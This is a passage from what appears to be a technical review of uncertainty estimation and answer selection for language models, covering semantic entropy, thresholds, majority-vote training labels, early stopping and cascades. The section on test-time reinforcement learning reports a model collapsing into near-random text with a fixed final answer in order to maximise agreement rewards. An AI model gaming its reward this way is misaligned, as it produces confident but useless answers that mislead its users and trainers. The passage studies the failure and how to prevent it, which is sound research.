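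On LiveCodeBench, DSDE had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.84 for four models, including Claude Opus 4.5. He and colleagues attribute its advantage over earlier scores to graded distances, but the formulas give reason for doubt. If no program crashes, SDE is exactly half the incoherence, and halving a score doesn't change its AUROC. Yet for GPT-4o-mini they report an AUROC of 0.83 for SDE and 0.53 for the incoherence-based measure. Such a large gap must have another cause, such as the inputs, the handling of crashes or how they ran the older method.

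These results also benefited from the benchmark's own test inputs, which He and colleagues altered to produce new ones. When they generated inputs without using the benchmark's, DSDE's AUROC for GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The lower figure is more realistic for new tasks, which usually come without test inputs. Increasing the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000 produced no measurable improvement on a subset of 50 tasks.

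The choice of problems seems to matter more than the programming language. On HumanEval-X, which has the same problems in several languages, DSDE had an AUROC of 0.76 for Python and 0.75 for Java. This suggests that Java itself does not explain the low Java scores Bouchard and colleagues found. Their Java problems came from MBPP, where Valentin and colleagues had also found many errors among programs that agreed.

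#### Tasks with many valid outputs

DSDE did much worse on BigCodeBench, with an AUROC of 0.67. The tasks there use many software libraries and often allow a range of valid outputs, so comparing outputs exactly would separate many correct programs. He and colleagues instead grouped programs by which conditions from the task description they satisfied. One condition might be that the returned list is sorted. This avoids some wrong splits, but it can merge programs that satisfy the same conditions and differ in other ways.

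#### When every program behaves alike

Graded distance does not help when a model repeats its mistake. If all the programs behave alike, there is only one cluster and no pair to compare, so SDE and DSDE are both zero. Both are still zero if every program crashes with the same error on every input, because He and colleagues put programs with matching errors in the same cluster.

Rare bugs also receive very low scores. If half of the programs are right, the other half fail on 1% of inputs, and none crash, SDE is at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0025. Semantic entropy for the same programs would be 0.69 nats if the grouping step found the difference. A low score may be acceptable if occasional errors are tolerable, but a program that fails on 1% of valid inputs is not functionally correct.

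### Too few samples

Even with perfect grouping, entropy estimated from a few samples is too low on average. Suppose a model produces two behaviours with equal probability, so the true entropy is 0.69 nats. Two samples show the same behaviour half the time, which gives an entropy of 0, and different behaviours the other half, which gives 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value.

A simple correction, which *Bias Analysis in Entropy Estimation* credits to Miller, adds a term that shrinks as the number of samples grows. *Complexity in animal communication* (2013) writes it as

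corrected entropy = measured entropy + (M − 1)/(2S)

where M is the number of clusters observed and S is the number of samples. For ten samples that split 7, 2 and 1, it raises the entropy from 0.80 to 0.90 nats.

In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) tested five models of up to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions. They found that semantic entropy was too low on average when it was estimated by counting how many of ten samples shared each meaning. They used the probability-weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples as a stand-in for the true value.

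To correct for clusters that the samples missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to allow for unseen species. It starts from the number of clusters with only one member, because many such clusters suggest that others remain unseen. If f of n samples are alone in their clusters, the estimated coverage is C = 1 − f/n. The Chao–Shen estimate of entropy is then

H = −Σ Cpᵢ log(Cpᵢ) / (1 − (1 − Cpᵢ)ⁿ)

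Multiplying by C leaves some probability for unseen clusters. The denominator is the estimated chance that cluster i appears in the sample, so dividing by it gives more weight to rare clusters. For the 7, 2, 1 split, C is 0.9 and the estimate is 1.00 nats.

McCabe and colleagues also developed a version that estimates the number of clusters partly from the entailment probabilities between answers. Its estimates came closest to the 100-sample value for every model and question set. For Llama-3.1-8B on biomedical questions, it reduced the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80. However, they took the clusters as given, and they note that frequent wrong splits could make the entropy too high instead.

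When all the samples fall in one cluster, the simple correction and the Chao–Shen method both leave the estimate at zero, even if the model would sometimes have given a different answer. The simple correction adds zero because M = 1, and the Chao–Shen estimate is zero because no sample is alone in its cluster, which makes C equal to 1. The version by McCabe and colleagues can still be positive if the entailment model assigns some probability to the answers differing in meaning, but they tested it only on answers to questions, not on programs.

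## Setting the threshold for accepting an answer

Selective generation requires choosing a threshold τ, the highest uncertainty at which the pipeline still accepts an answer. Raising τ lets through more right answers and more wrong ones. Evaluating a threshold requires three rates, which are easy to confuse.

### Three different rates

The true acceptance rate is the share of right answers that the pipeline accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Researchers mostly report these two rates, but the error rate among accepted answers matters most to someone who sees only those answers.

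Suppose a model gets 60 tasks right and 40 wrong, and the semantic entropy is zero for 45 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones. The table also includes a looser threshold for comparison.

| Threshold | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 12 | 75% | 30% | 21% |
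| 0.5 nats | 54 | 20 | 90% | 50% | 27% |
| None (accept everything) | 60 | 40 | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The strictest threshold rejects 70% of the wrong answers, yet about one accepted answer in five is still wrong.

As with the finance questions earlier, the share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on how often the model is wrong overall. With the same acceptance rates of 75% for correct answers and 30% for wrong ones, that share is 4% if the model gets 10% of tasks wrong and 62% if it gets 80% wrong.

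### Ties at zero

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0 in this example removes eight wrong answers. The other twelve have the same score as the 45 most confident right answers. Entropy can't be negative, so any lower threshold rejects every answer.

If the pipeline accepted only a random third of the tied answers, it would accept 15 right answers and 4 wrong ones, lowering the false acceptance rate from 30% to 10%. But 21% of the accepted answers would still be wrong. Random rejection can achieve any false acceptance rate without making the accepted answers more reliable.

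More samples can't break the tie if the model repeats its mistake every time, so the pipeline needs another kind of evidence.

Ties of this sort probably affect the selective-generation results of Wei and colleagues. In their experiment, the pipeline returns the longest program in the largest cluster, and hidden tests determine whether it is right. They report true acceptance rates at false acceptance rates of 5% and 10%:

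| Model | Right before selection | True acceptance at 5% false acceptance | True acceptance at 10% false acceptance | Errors among accepted, at 5% | Errors among accepted, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 40% | 62% | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 70% | 18% | 36% | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 89% | 41% | 81% | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The second column and the last two are calculated from their other figures. Wei and colleagues also report how often the accept-or-reject decision was correct, which depends on the share of right programs. Their text attributes those accuracies to the 10% setting, but the numbers fit only the 5% setting. If the accuracies are for the 5% setting, every uncertainty score they tested gives the same share of right programs for a given model.

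For two of the models, the true acceptance rate doubles when the false acceptance rate doubles. This is probably because no real threshold gives a false acceptance rate of 5% or 10% for these models. If accepting only zero-entropy programs already accepts more than 10% of the wrong ones, the figures for 5% and 10% must come from a straight line between that point and accepting nothing. Wei and colleagues don't describe how they obtained the figures, so this is an inference, but their results for entailment-based clusters support it. Those clusters put nearly all programs together, so ties are even more common, and the true acceptance rate doubles for all three models.

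If the inference is right, it also sets an upper limit on the share of wrong programs with zero entropy. A true acceptance rate can't exceed 100%, so the straight line must end at a false acceptance rate of at most 28% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 12% for gpt-oss-20B. Between 10% and 28% of Qwen3-Coder-30B's wrong programs would pass the strictest threshold.

The gpt-oss-20B results are much better for a user even though the false acceptance rates are the same. That model gets only 11% of the tasks wrong, so accepting a tenth of its errors adds few wrong programs to a large number of right ones. A later section covers how Wei and colleagues get higher true acceptance rates by pooling samples from two models.

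### Two favourable results

Sharma and David report that a threshold on entropy almost eliminated false acceptances for an older GPT-3.5 model. They counted the model's top-ranked program for a LiveCodeBench problem as right if it passed more than 90% of the tests. They chose the threshold that gave the most accurate decisions on half of the problems, tested it on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The decisions were correct 81.2% of the time when they weighted samples by probability and 77.8% when they counted each sample equally. With a threshold on the program's own probability, the decisions were correct 36.5% of the time.

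The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.01% in its results and 0.02% in its introduction. Neither can be correct as written, because the benchmark has 831 problems and a single false acceptance would be at least 0.12% of them. In the results, the correct decisions, false positives and false negatives add up to roughly 100%, so they appear to be shares of all problems. The sums are closer to 100% if 0.01 is a fraction, which would make the rate 1%. Even 1% would be a good result, especially for a method that treats two programs as the same when its search for a difference runs out of time.

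The test set also made the task easier. The model got most problems wrong, so a rule that rejected everything would have looked accurate. To prevent this, Sharma and David randomly discarded some of the wrong answers. That shouldn't change the true or false acceptance rate much, but it lowers the error rate among accepted answers. If half of the remaining answers were right and 1% of all decisions were false acceptances, about 3% of accepted answers would be wrong. With the same true and false acceptance rates but only 20% of answers right, 11% of accepted answers would be wrong.

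The second favourable result comes from Ravuri's (2025) MIT master's thesis, *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, which describes the functional clustering method of Ravuri and Amarasinghe. The method accepted a program if the largest cluster contained at least a chosen share of the samples. The main results are for the 219 LiveCodeBench tasks described earlier, with programs from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. According to the abstract, the method reduced the error rate of returned answers from about 65% to 2%, and a stricter threshold reduced it to 0% while still answering 15.6% of the tasks.

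The 15.6% figure excludes the seven tasks that allow several valid outputs. Over all 219 tasks, the strict threshold returned 33 correct programs (15.1%) and no wrong ones. With only 33 programs, the true error rate could still be as high as 8.7%, at 95% confidence. Ravuri also chose the threshold on these same tasks to exclude every error, so it would probably let some through on new tasks.

The 2% is a share of all tasks, including those on which the pipeline abstained, as the thesis's intermediate setting shows. That setting allowed 1% errors and returned 36 correct programs. It must also have returned at least one wrong program, because otherwise the zero-error setting would have returned the same 36. One wrong program out of 37 is 2.7%, so the 1% can't be a share of the returned programs. By the same count, the 2% setting returned 68 correct programs and up to four wrong ones, so about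 5% of the returned programs were wrong, far below the 51% error rate from choosing the largest cluster without a threshold.

The strict threshold required 57 of the 100 programs to agree. Each of the two models wrote only 50, so every accepted cluster contained programs from both, and the zero-error result depends on agreement between them. Ravuri also tested models separately, using looser thresholds that kept as many correct programs as a single attempt would produce on average. Of the accepted programs, 10% were wrong for GPT-4o, 13% for GPT-4.1 and 36% for Claude 3 Haiku.

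#### What the remaining errors were

Ravuri inspected the confident errors and concluded that they came from misunderstood task descriptions. The evidence for this is good on HumanEval, where GPT-4o wrote all the programs. Four tasks had wrong programs above the 2% threshold. One task was to sort a list of numbers by the sum of their digits, but its description didn't explain how to treat the minus sign in a negative number. After Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each of the four descriptions, GPT-4o solved all four tasks with high agreement.

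The errors on LiveCodeBench were more varied. In 14 tasks the programs ignored a stated constraint, and in 17 others they used an algorithm that doesn't solve the problem, which isn't always a misreading. A small number of confident mistakes had pushed the threshold so high that the pipeline rejected dozens of correct programs. With all tasks included, it could return 33 correct programs without any errors. Excluding the first group of tasks raised this to 54, and excluding both groups raised it to 78.

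The thesis also proves that more samples make the method exponentially more reliable, but the proof concerns only luck in sampling. Suppose a cluster has a true share C of the model's output, below the threshold τ. The probability that its share of n samples still reaches τ is at most

exp(−n × [τ log(τ/C) + (1 − τ) log((1 − τ)/(1 − C))])

For C = 0.4, τ = 0.6 and n = 100, this is 0.03%. The formula doesn't depend on whether the cluster's answer is right, so a wrong cluster with a true share of 90% would pass the same threshold almost every time.

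### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

A threshold that worked on past tasks may have done so by luck. Several methods account for this by calculating an upper limit on the error rate from labelled examples, which are tasks whose answers somebody can check. The best-known family is conformal prediction, which typically produces a set of answers that contains a correct answer with a chosen probability. Related methods for selective prediction set a threshold for accepting a single answer.

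Jeong, Kim and Park (2025), in *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation*, adapted selective prediction to programs. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect programming tasks with reference solutions, and run each solution on automatically generated inputs to create tests.
2. Have the model write a program for each task, and use the tests to label it right or wrong.
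3. Give each program a confidence score. Jeong and colleagues mainly used the average log-probability of its tokens.
4. For a possible threshold, count the programs it would accept and how many of those are wrong. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate.
5. Choose the threshold that accepts the most programs while keeping the upper limit within a target.

The fourth step protects against luck. If none of the accepted programs is wrong, the limit comes from the same formula as the number of comparisons needed to show low incoherence. With 90% confidence (δ = 0.1), it takes 45 accepted programs without an error to show that the error rate is below 5%, and 230 to show that it is below 1%. The actual procedure needs somewhat more programs because it tries several thresholds and allows for tests that mislabel a program.

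The guarantee is that

P(error rate among accepted programs ≤ upper limit) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability refers to the random choice of labelled tasks. If many developers each collected their own labelled tasks and followed the procedure with δ = 0.1, at least 90% of them would get an upper limit that held.

Jeong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on APPS, a large set of programming problems, with a target error rate of 30%. Selection reduced the error rate from 43% to 22%, and the pipeline answered 34% of the tasks. On Mercury, where only 17% of the programs were wrong before selection, the pipeline accepted nearly all of them.

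These figures use a lenient definition of a right program. In the APPS experiment, a program counted as right if the tests showed, with high confidence, that it gave the correct output on at least 65% of random test inputs. A program could therefore fail a third of the tests, and be far from functionally correct, but still count as right. Under a stricter definition, more programs would count as wrong, and the pipeline would have to abstain more often to meet the same target.

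The procedure works with any score, including agreement, but it can't separate answers with the same score. In the example with 100 tasks, the lowest error rate any entropy threshold can achieve is 21%. With a target of 5%, the procedure would find no suitable threshold and would return the lowest limit it could guarantee, so the developer would learn of the problem before relying on the pipeline. Jeong and colleagues found no suitable threshold for the older model CodeLlama, whose token probabilities were too poor a guide to meet even the 30% target.

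#### An average over similar tasks

The guarantee covers accepted answers as a group. Suppose 4% of the accepted tasks involve leap years, and the model makes the same mistake on all of them. The pipeline can still meet a 5% limit on the overall error rate, but a user who submits only leap-year tasks would find that every accepted answer is wrong.

It also requires new tasks to come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which Jeong and colleagues list as a limitation. Harder tasks raise the error rate among accepted answers even if the acceptance rates stay the same, and those rates may change too. Ravuri needed agreement thresholds of 0.34 to 0.57 on LiveCodeBench but 0.70 to 0.84 on HumanEval for the same range of error rates. Part of that gap arises because the LiveCodeBench samples came from two models, which makes large clusters rarer, but a threshold from one setup would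 still have been wrong for the other. Replacing the model with a newer version can also make the threshold wrong, so the developer should recalculate it each time.

### When majority answers become training labels

Some training methods use the model's majority answer in place of a known right answer, however small the majority is. A mistake then affects the model's later answers as well as the current one.

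Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced one such method, test-time reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer becomes the label. Training then treats this label as the correct answer, giving a reward of 1 to answers that match it and 0 to the rest. On the AIME 2024 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% without any known answers. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its GPQA score fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. On another mathematics benchmark, the improvement was close to that from training the same model on the true answers.

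Only 37% of the AIME labels were right at the start, yet 92% of the rewards were right. This is possible because a wrong answer that differs from a wrong label still earns 0, as it should. Suppose two of ten answers share a mistake and the other eight each contain a different one. The shared answer becomes the label, which is wrong, but eight of the ten rewards are correct. The model's answers were similarly scattered before training, when the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total on average.

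Repeated errors remove this protection. If nine of the ten answers share a mistake and the tenth is right, all ten rewards are wrong. When the label is wrong, the share of wrong rewards equals the share of answers that match the label plus the share that are right. The method therefore works best when the model's wrong answers differ from each other, but training makes its answers agree more.

#### Agreement without accuracy

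In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model for longer with a nearly identical method. On two training sets, the method did about as well as training on the true answers. On the third, a harder set of 17,398 problems called DAPO, accuracy on separate test problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on the true answers kept improving the model.

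When the model collapsed, the rewards for agreement rose sharply. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. This maximizes the rewards, because identical answers always match the majority. No uncertainty threshold would reject these answers, because the semantic entropy of the answers to every question is zero.

A less extreme version occurred when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model directly on the 30 AIME 2024 problems. It settled on a single answer for nearly every problem, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that once all the answers to such a small set of problems agree, the rewards no longer change the model. When a model gives the same answer every time to nearly every problem, agreement between its samples is almost useless for telling which answers are right. If the model that reached 40.2% in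 the experiment by Zuo and colleagues settled in the same way, about 60% of its unanimous answers were wrong.

Later results are mixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran Zuo and colleagues' method on five small models and six benchmarks. Accuracy improved in 23 of the 30 combinations, fell in four and collapsed in three. The results for Qwen2.5 models of three sizes show how much depends on the model and the questions:

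| Model | AMC, before and after | MMLU-Pro mathematics, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22.0% → 33.6% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 34.3% → 44.8% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% → 52.7% | 72.4% → 76.1% |

In one of the collapsed runs, the 1.5B model on AIME 2025, agreement rose towards 100% while accuracy fell to zero.

Drawing more answers for each vote doesn't prevent this, because it only makes the vote more likely to match the answer the model prefers. Wang and colleagues calculate how quickly this happens for questions with two possible answers. If the model's preference is always at least γ away from an even split and each vote uses m answers, the share of wrong labels differs from the share of questions on which the model prefers the wrong answer by at most exp(−2mγ²). For γ = 0.2, this limit is 8 percentage points with 32 answers and 0.6 percentage points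 with 64.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which training rewards a wrong majority answer, making its majority larger in the next round. If a model gives a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, and a cautious pipeline would abstain. If training then raises the wrong answer's share to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20 nats, and the same pipeline might accept the answer. The share of questions with a wrong majority also rises steeply as questions get harder.

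*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared several methods that reward a model using only its own outputs. Performance rose and then fell under every method, and the methods differed only in how soon it began to fall.

#### Attempts to prevent the collapse

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes using a majority answer as a label only when agreement is strong. This removes labels chosen by a close vote, but a repeated error still passes, as it does with a zero-entropy threshold. Wang and colleagues instead make smaller updates when the vote is close. Their method did at least as well as the best alternative in 24 of 30 combinations, and on MMLU-Pro mathematics the smallest Qwen model improved to 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%. The method still collapsed on AIME 2025 for two of the five models.

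Other methods keep the labels from changing with the model's answers. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward partly from outside the model being trained. Shafayat and colleagues calculated all the majority answers before training and kept them fixed, which prevented the collapse and gave about the same accuracy. Fixed labels can still be wrong, but they can't get worse as the model changes. Shafayat and colleagues also delayed the collapse by training only on the easiest third of the problems, even when they identified those problems by agreement alone.

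The simplest remedy tested was to stop training before performance declined, which requires some problems with known answers. Setting aside 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, was enough to find a stopping point close to peak performance on all the other test sets.

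## Accepting early: stopping rules and cascades

Drawing dozens of samples for every question is expensive. In *Escape Sky-high Cost*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report that running GPT-4 on a full mathematics benchmark with 64 samples per problem costs about $2,000. Many pipelines therefore stop as soon as the answer seems settled. Some draw fewer independent samples, others cut short a single long chain of reasoning, and cascades accept a cheap model's answer without running a stronger one. These designs fail in different ways.

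### Drawing fewer samples

In *Let's Sample Step by Step*, Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues (2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which checks after every sample whether the leading answer is likely to stay ahead. To keep the calculation simple, it compares only the two most common answers. Before sampling, it treats every possible split between them as equally likely. If the first n samples all agree, the probability that their answer really is the more common of the two is

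1 − 0.5ⁿ⁺¹

Three matching samples give 0.9375 and four give 0.969, so with the usual threshold of 0.95 the method stops after four. If one sample disagrees, it needs six matching samples to stop.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo, this rule used an average of 10 samples per question instead of 40, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 76.2%. For programs, Aggarwal and colleagues applied the rule to the outputs on each test input and averaged the resulting probabilities. That reduced the average number of programs per problem from 313 to 174, with slightly higher accuracy.

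Li and colleagues' Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws samples in batches of five, or eight for the MATH benchmark. It stops when every answer in a batch is the same. If that never happens, it takes a vote over all 40 samples, or 64 for MATH. On GSM8K, GPT-4 needed 8 samples per question and had the same accuracy as with a full vote (89.3%). The method saves very few samples when a model's answers are scattered. Llama-2 7B used an average of 62.5 of its 64 samples on MATH.

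Both methods aim to match the full vote. Li and colleagues calculate that a batch of eight samples has at most a 0.2% chance of agreeing on an answer that isn't the model's most common one. Their figure is an approximation, and the exact limit is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4% per batch. But this guarantee concerns the model's most common answer, which can be wrong. GPT-4's full vote was wrong on 10.7% of the GSM8K questions, and stopping early kept the same error rate.

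Ding found the same pattern when simulating a stop-at-agreement rule on the coursework data. The rule used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, and the answers were wrong 60.3% of the time either way. Agreement was a good guide to when more sampling wouldn't help, but a poor guide to which answers to trust.

#### How stopping early hides uncertainty

Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, and a pipeline stops if the first three samples agree. All three are wrong with probability 0.7³ = 0.343 and right with probability 0.3³ = 0.027. The pipeline stops 37% of the time, and 93% of those stops accept the wrong answer. Requiring five matching samples raises that share to 98.6%, because a stricter rule favours the model's most frequent answer even more.

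A vote over 40 samples would almost always be wrong on this question too, so stopping early lowers accuracy very little. But it hides the disagreement that would serve as a warning. Three matching samples have a semantic entropy of zero, while 40 samples would split roughly 28 to 12, with an entropy of 0.61 nats, and a cautious pipeline would abstain.

Stopping at the first unanimous batch makes this worse. On this question, a batch of five is unanimous 17% of the time, but the chance of at least one unanimous batch in eight is 78%. If the pipeline measures uncertainty only on the last batch it drew, the result will usually be zero. Computing the score from every sample drawn so far would help, except when the first batch is unanimous. A threshold chosen on fixed sets of 40 samples will also have a different error rate when the pipeline can stop early, so the developer has to choose it again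 with the stopping rule in place.

### When the full vote isn't worth matching

When a model's most common answer is wrong, a majority vote can do worse than a single sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often this happens, using 64 answers per question from two small models on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B.

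Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. Losses were common but mostly smaller than the gains. For example, if a model repeats the same mistake whenever it is wrong, voting lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points on a question it answers correctly 20% of the time, and raises accuracy by about 40 points on a question it answers correctly 60% of the time.

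The percentages are less alarming than they sound, because a model that gets almost two-thirds of the questions wrong is bound to favour a wrong answer on many of them. Llama also scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

Bahuguna then tried to use early agreement to decide how much voting each question needed. The pipeline drew eight samples and returned their most common answer if at least six agreed. Otherwise, it voted over 64 samples. This used about 40 samples per question for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and accuracy was almost the same as when voting over 64 every time (36.8% and 31.2%). None of the 22 settings tested did meaningfully better.

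Using the answer key to choose the best number of samples for each question would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. The agreement rule had little chance of reaching these accuracies. Much of the gain comes from not voting on questions where the most common answer is wrong, and the rule always returns the most common answer among either eight samples or 64.

#### Later corrections

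Bahuguna has revised the paper twice. In the first version, Bahuguna argued that the agreement rule and a similar rule based on token entropy both failed because confidence doesn't track correctness. Bahuguna withdrew this explanation in the second version because the entropy rule had averaged over about 600 tokens of reasoning, so it mostly measured how predictable the prose was. The paper now gives no cause for the agreement rule's failure.

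The second version also measured confidence at the answer token, as the gap in log-probability between the chosen option and the next best. Across questions, large gaps were somewhat more common for right answers (82%) than for wrong ones (76%), but there was no detectable difference among different answers to the same question. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the odds for the chosen option over the next best were typically hundreds of millions to one.

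The third version recalculated the best-case accuracies and notes that they are too optimistic, because the same samples were used both to choose the number of votes and to measure the result. The realistic room for improvement is nearer 10 to 14 points than 14 to 17. The third version also no longer supports three comparisons involving a method that estimates the best number of samples from a few draws, because the results changed with the random seed. The figures for how often voting lowers accuracy did not change.

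### A guarantee about the most common answer

If a test for agreement has a 5% error rate at one fixed sample size, repeating it after each new sample and stopping at the first success can make that rate much higher. In *CITE*, Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026) offer a method whose error rate holds no matter when sampling stops.

The user names a target answer r in advance, and the method tests whether r is the model's single most common answer. The test works like a series of bets against a competing answer a. Starting from a stake of 1, each sample that gives r multiplies the stake by 1 + λ, and each sample that gives a multiplies it by 1 − λ. If N(r) and N(a) are the numbers of votes, the stake becomes

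E = (1 + λ)^N(r) × (1 − λ)^N(a)

If r is no more common than a, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The method divides a total error rate of 5% equally among three ways it could go wrong, so α is 1/60 and the stake has to reach 60. With λ = 0.5, twelve votes for r and one for a are enough, since 1.5¹² × 0.5 ≈ 65. The full method averages over several values of λ.

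The method must also rule out a common answer that hasn't appeared yet. After 13 samples, an unseen answer could still have a probability of up to about 33%, so the method needs evidence that r's probability is higher than that. When a model's answers are concentrated, this takes few samples. On emergency-room cases, the method certified at least 98% of Qwen3-30B's targets after about 12 samples on average.

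None of this shows whether r is true. In the earlier example, where the model gives a wrong answer 70% of the time, the method would be correct to certify that answer, because it is the most common one. Certifying the right answer would count as the error, and the method would keep the probability of that below 5%. Ota and colleagues state that their guarantee is separate from correctness, and suggest combining it with other evidence about whether the answer is right.

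### Cutting one chain of reasoning short

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before answering. To save tokens, a pipeline can interrupt the reasoning at intervals, add a prompt such as "Final Answer:", and read the model's current answer. Each such reading is called a probe. The reasoning then continues unaffected by the probe, and the pipeline stops it once several probes in a row give the same answer.

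Agreement between these probes resembles self-consistency but is weaker evidence, because every probe continues the same unfinished text, each from a slightly later point. It shows that this one line of reasoning hasn't changed its answer recently. Self-consistency compares independent samples, so agreement there shows that the model tends to reach the same answer when it starts afresh.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) tested how well such rules work. The researchers recorded complete chains of reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B on three sets of competition mathematics problems, then worked out where each rule would have stopped them. Because the chains were fixed, applying a rule could not change the reasoning.

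The researchers tested 3,520 rules fixed in advance. The rules varied in how many recent probes they considered (1 to 30), what share had to agree, how often they probed, and how much reasoning had to come first. To pass, a rule had to meet at least one of three standards: lose at most 1 percentage point of accuracy and save 10% of tokens, lose at most 2 points and save 20%, or lose at most 3.5 points and save 30%. It also had to save tokens in most of the settings tested, so that it couldn't pass just because large savings in a few settings raised its average.

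None of the 3,520 rules passed. Only 40 kept the loss within 1 point, and none of those saved more than 0.2% of tokens.

How close the rules came to passing depends on the averaging. Mo and colleagues gave each combination of model, benchmark and random seed equal weight, so a set of six problems counted as much as a set of 100. Weighting every problem equally makes the failure look much less complete, although still no rule passed. The best rule within the 1-point limit then saved 9.1%, just short of the required 10%.

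#### Answers the model hadn't reached

Mo and colleagues took 1,500 chains for the MATH-500 problems and checked the answer at the first point where three probes in a row agreed and none contained a hedge such as "wait". That answer was right 50.5% of the time, compared with 90.7% when the same chains were left to finish.

The correct answer to one problem was a cosine of −24/25. The first 27 probes, covering nearly half of the reasoning, all returned 0. The model later found the right answer and kept it, but even a rule requiring 24 matching probes would already have stopped on 0. On another problem, finding what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches, the probes repeatedly returned the letter D, although the question had no lettered options.

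These early answers depend a lot on how the probe is worded. When the researchers interrupted the same text with two differently worded probes, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning, but 16% of the time in the final third. A model that had already settled on a wrong answer should have given that answer to both probes.

Two annotators also labelled 134 cases in which the probes agreed on a wrong answer. In 57% the model hadn't settled on any answer, and in 19% the probe had produced an answer in the wrong format. The model had settled on the wrong answer in only 25%. Most of these failures therefore differ from the repeated mistakes in independent samples, where the model finishes its reasoning and still gets the same wrong answer. The percentages may differ elsewhere, because the cases came from one model with a limit of 3,072 tokens, and short chains contain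 more unfinished reasoning.

#### Asking for longer agreement

Requiring more matching probes in a row makes stops safer but later. With 12, the rule saved 32% of tokens, and 10.6% of its stops were premature, meaning the model later abandoned the answer. With 24, those figures fell to 13% and 7.0%. With 30, the rule saved only 8% of tokens, and the share of premature stops was no lower than with 24.

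At 12 probes, there were 216 premature stops. Had the model continued, it would have corrected a wrong answer in 155 of them, replaced one wrong answer with another in 45, and abandoned a right answer for a wrong one in 16. Some imbalance is expected because more than 90% of these chains ended correctly, so stopping early could lose more right answers than it could save. These counts exclude chains that hit the length limit. Counting those as failures raises the last figure from 16 to 57, still far fewer than the 155 lost corrections.

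CertaIndex, a released stopping rule, did much worse. It stops a single chain once three probes give the same answer without hedging. At its default setting, it lost 56 to 70 points of accuracy while saving 77% to 90% of tokens. Its developers had reported results on an easier benchmark, where answers settle sooner.

#### Stopping on confidence instead

Mo and colleagues ran the same test on DEER, a method by Yang and colleagues (2025). DEER prompts the model for a trial answer at natural breaks in the reasoning and stops if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability. DEER met all three combinations of accuracy and saving.

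| Stopping rule | Accuracy lost, in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, most economical rule losing at most 1 point | 0.9 | 0.2% |
| Agreement, most accurate rule saving at least 10% | 2.7 | 10.9% |
| Agreement, most accurate rule saving at least 20% | 6.2 | 20.2% |
| DEER, confidence threshold 0.995 | 0.3 | 28.2% |
| DEER, confidence threshold 0.99 | 1.0 | 29.6% |
| DEER, confidence threshold 0.97 | 2.8 | 31.9% |

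DEER differs from the agreement rules in both where it checks and what it checks. The researchers tested each change alone and measured the largest saving that kept the loss within 1 point. Checking agreement at DEER's breaks raised this saving from 0.2% to 3.9%, while checking confidence at the original fixed intervals raised it from 0.2% to 13.9%. Of DEER's 28.1-percentage-point advantage, the researchers attribute 13.7 points to using confidence, 8.9 to where it checks and 5.5 to the overhead it avoids by probing less often.

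The result depends on the version of DEER. The table shows the stronger of the two versions that Mo and colleagues tested. The other gained 0.8 points on Qwen3-8B but lost 4.8 on the DeepSeek model.

The comparison also measures accuracy relative to the finished chain. If a model settles confidently on a wrong answer that it would never have corrected, DEER will stop there and lose no accuracy by this measure. DEER can't fix such errors, though it avoids stopping a model that is about to correct itself.

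### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap model first and passes the task to a stronger one only if it doesn't accept the cheap model's answer. This saves money on the tasks that never reach the stronger model, but it also means the stronger model can't correct any wrong answers the cascade accepts on those tasks.

Wei and colleagues built a cascade called CAS for programming-contest problems. Such problems come with a few public tests, which the models may use, and hidden tests that decide whether a program is right. CAS works as follows:

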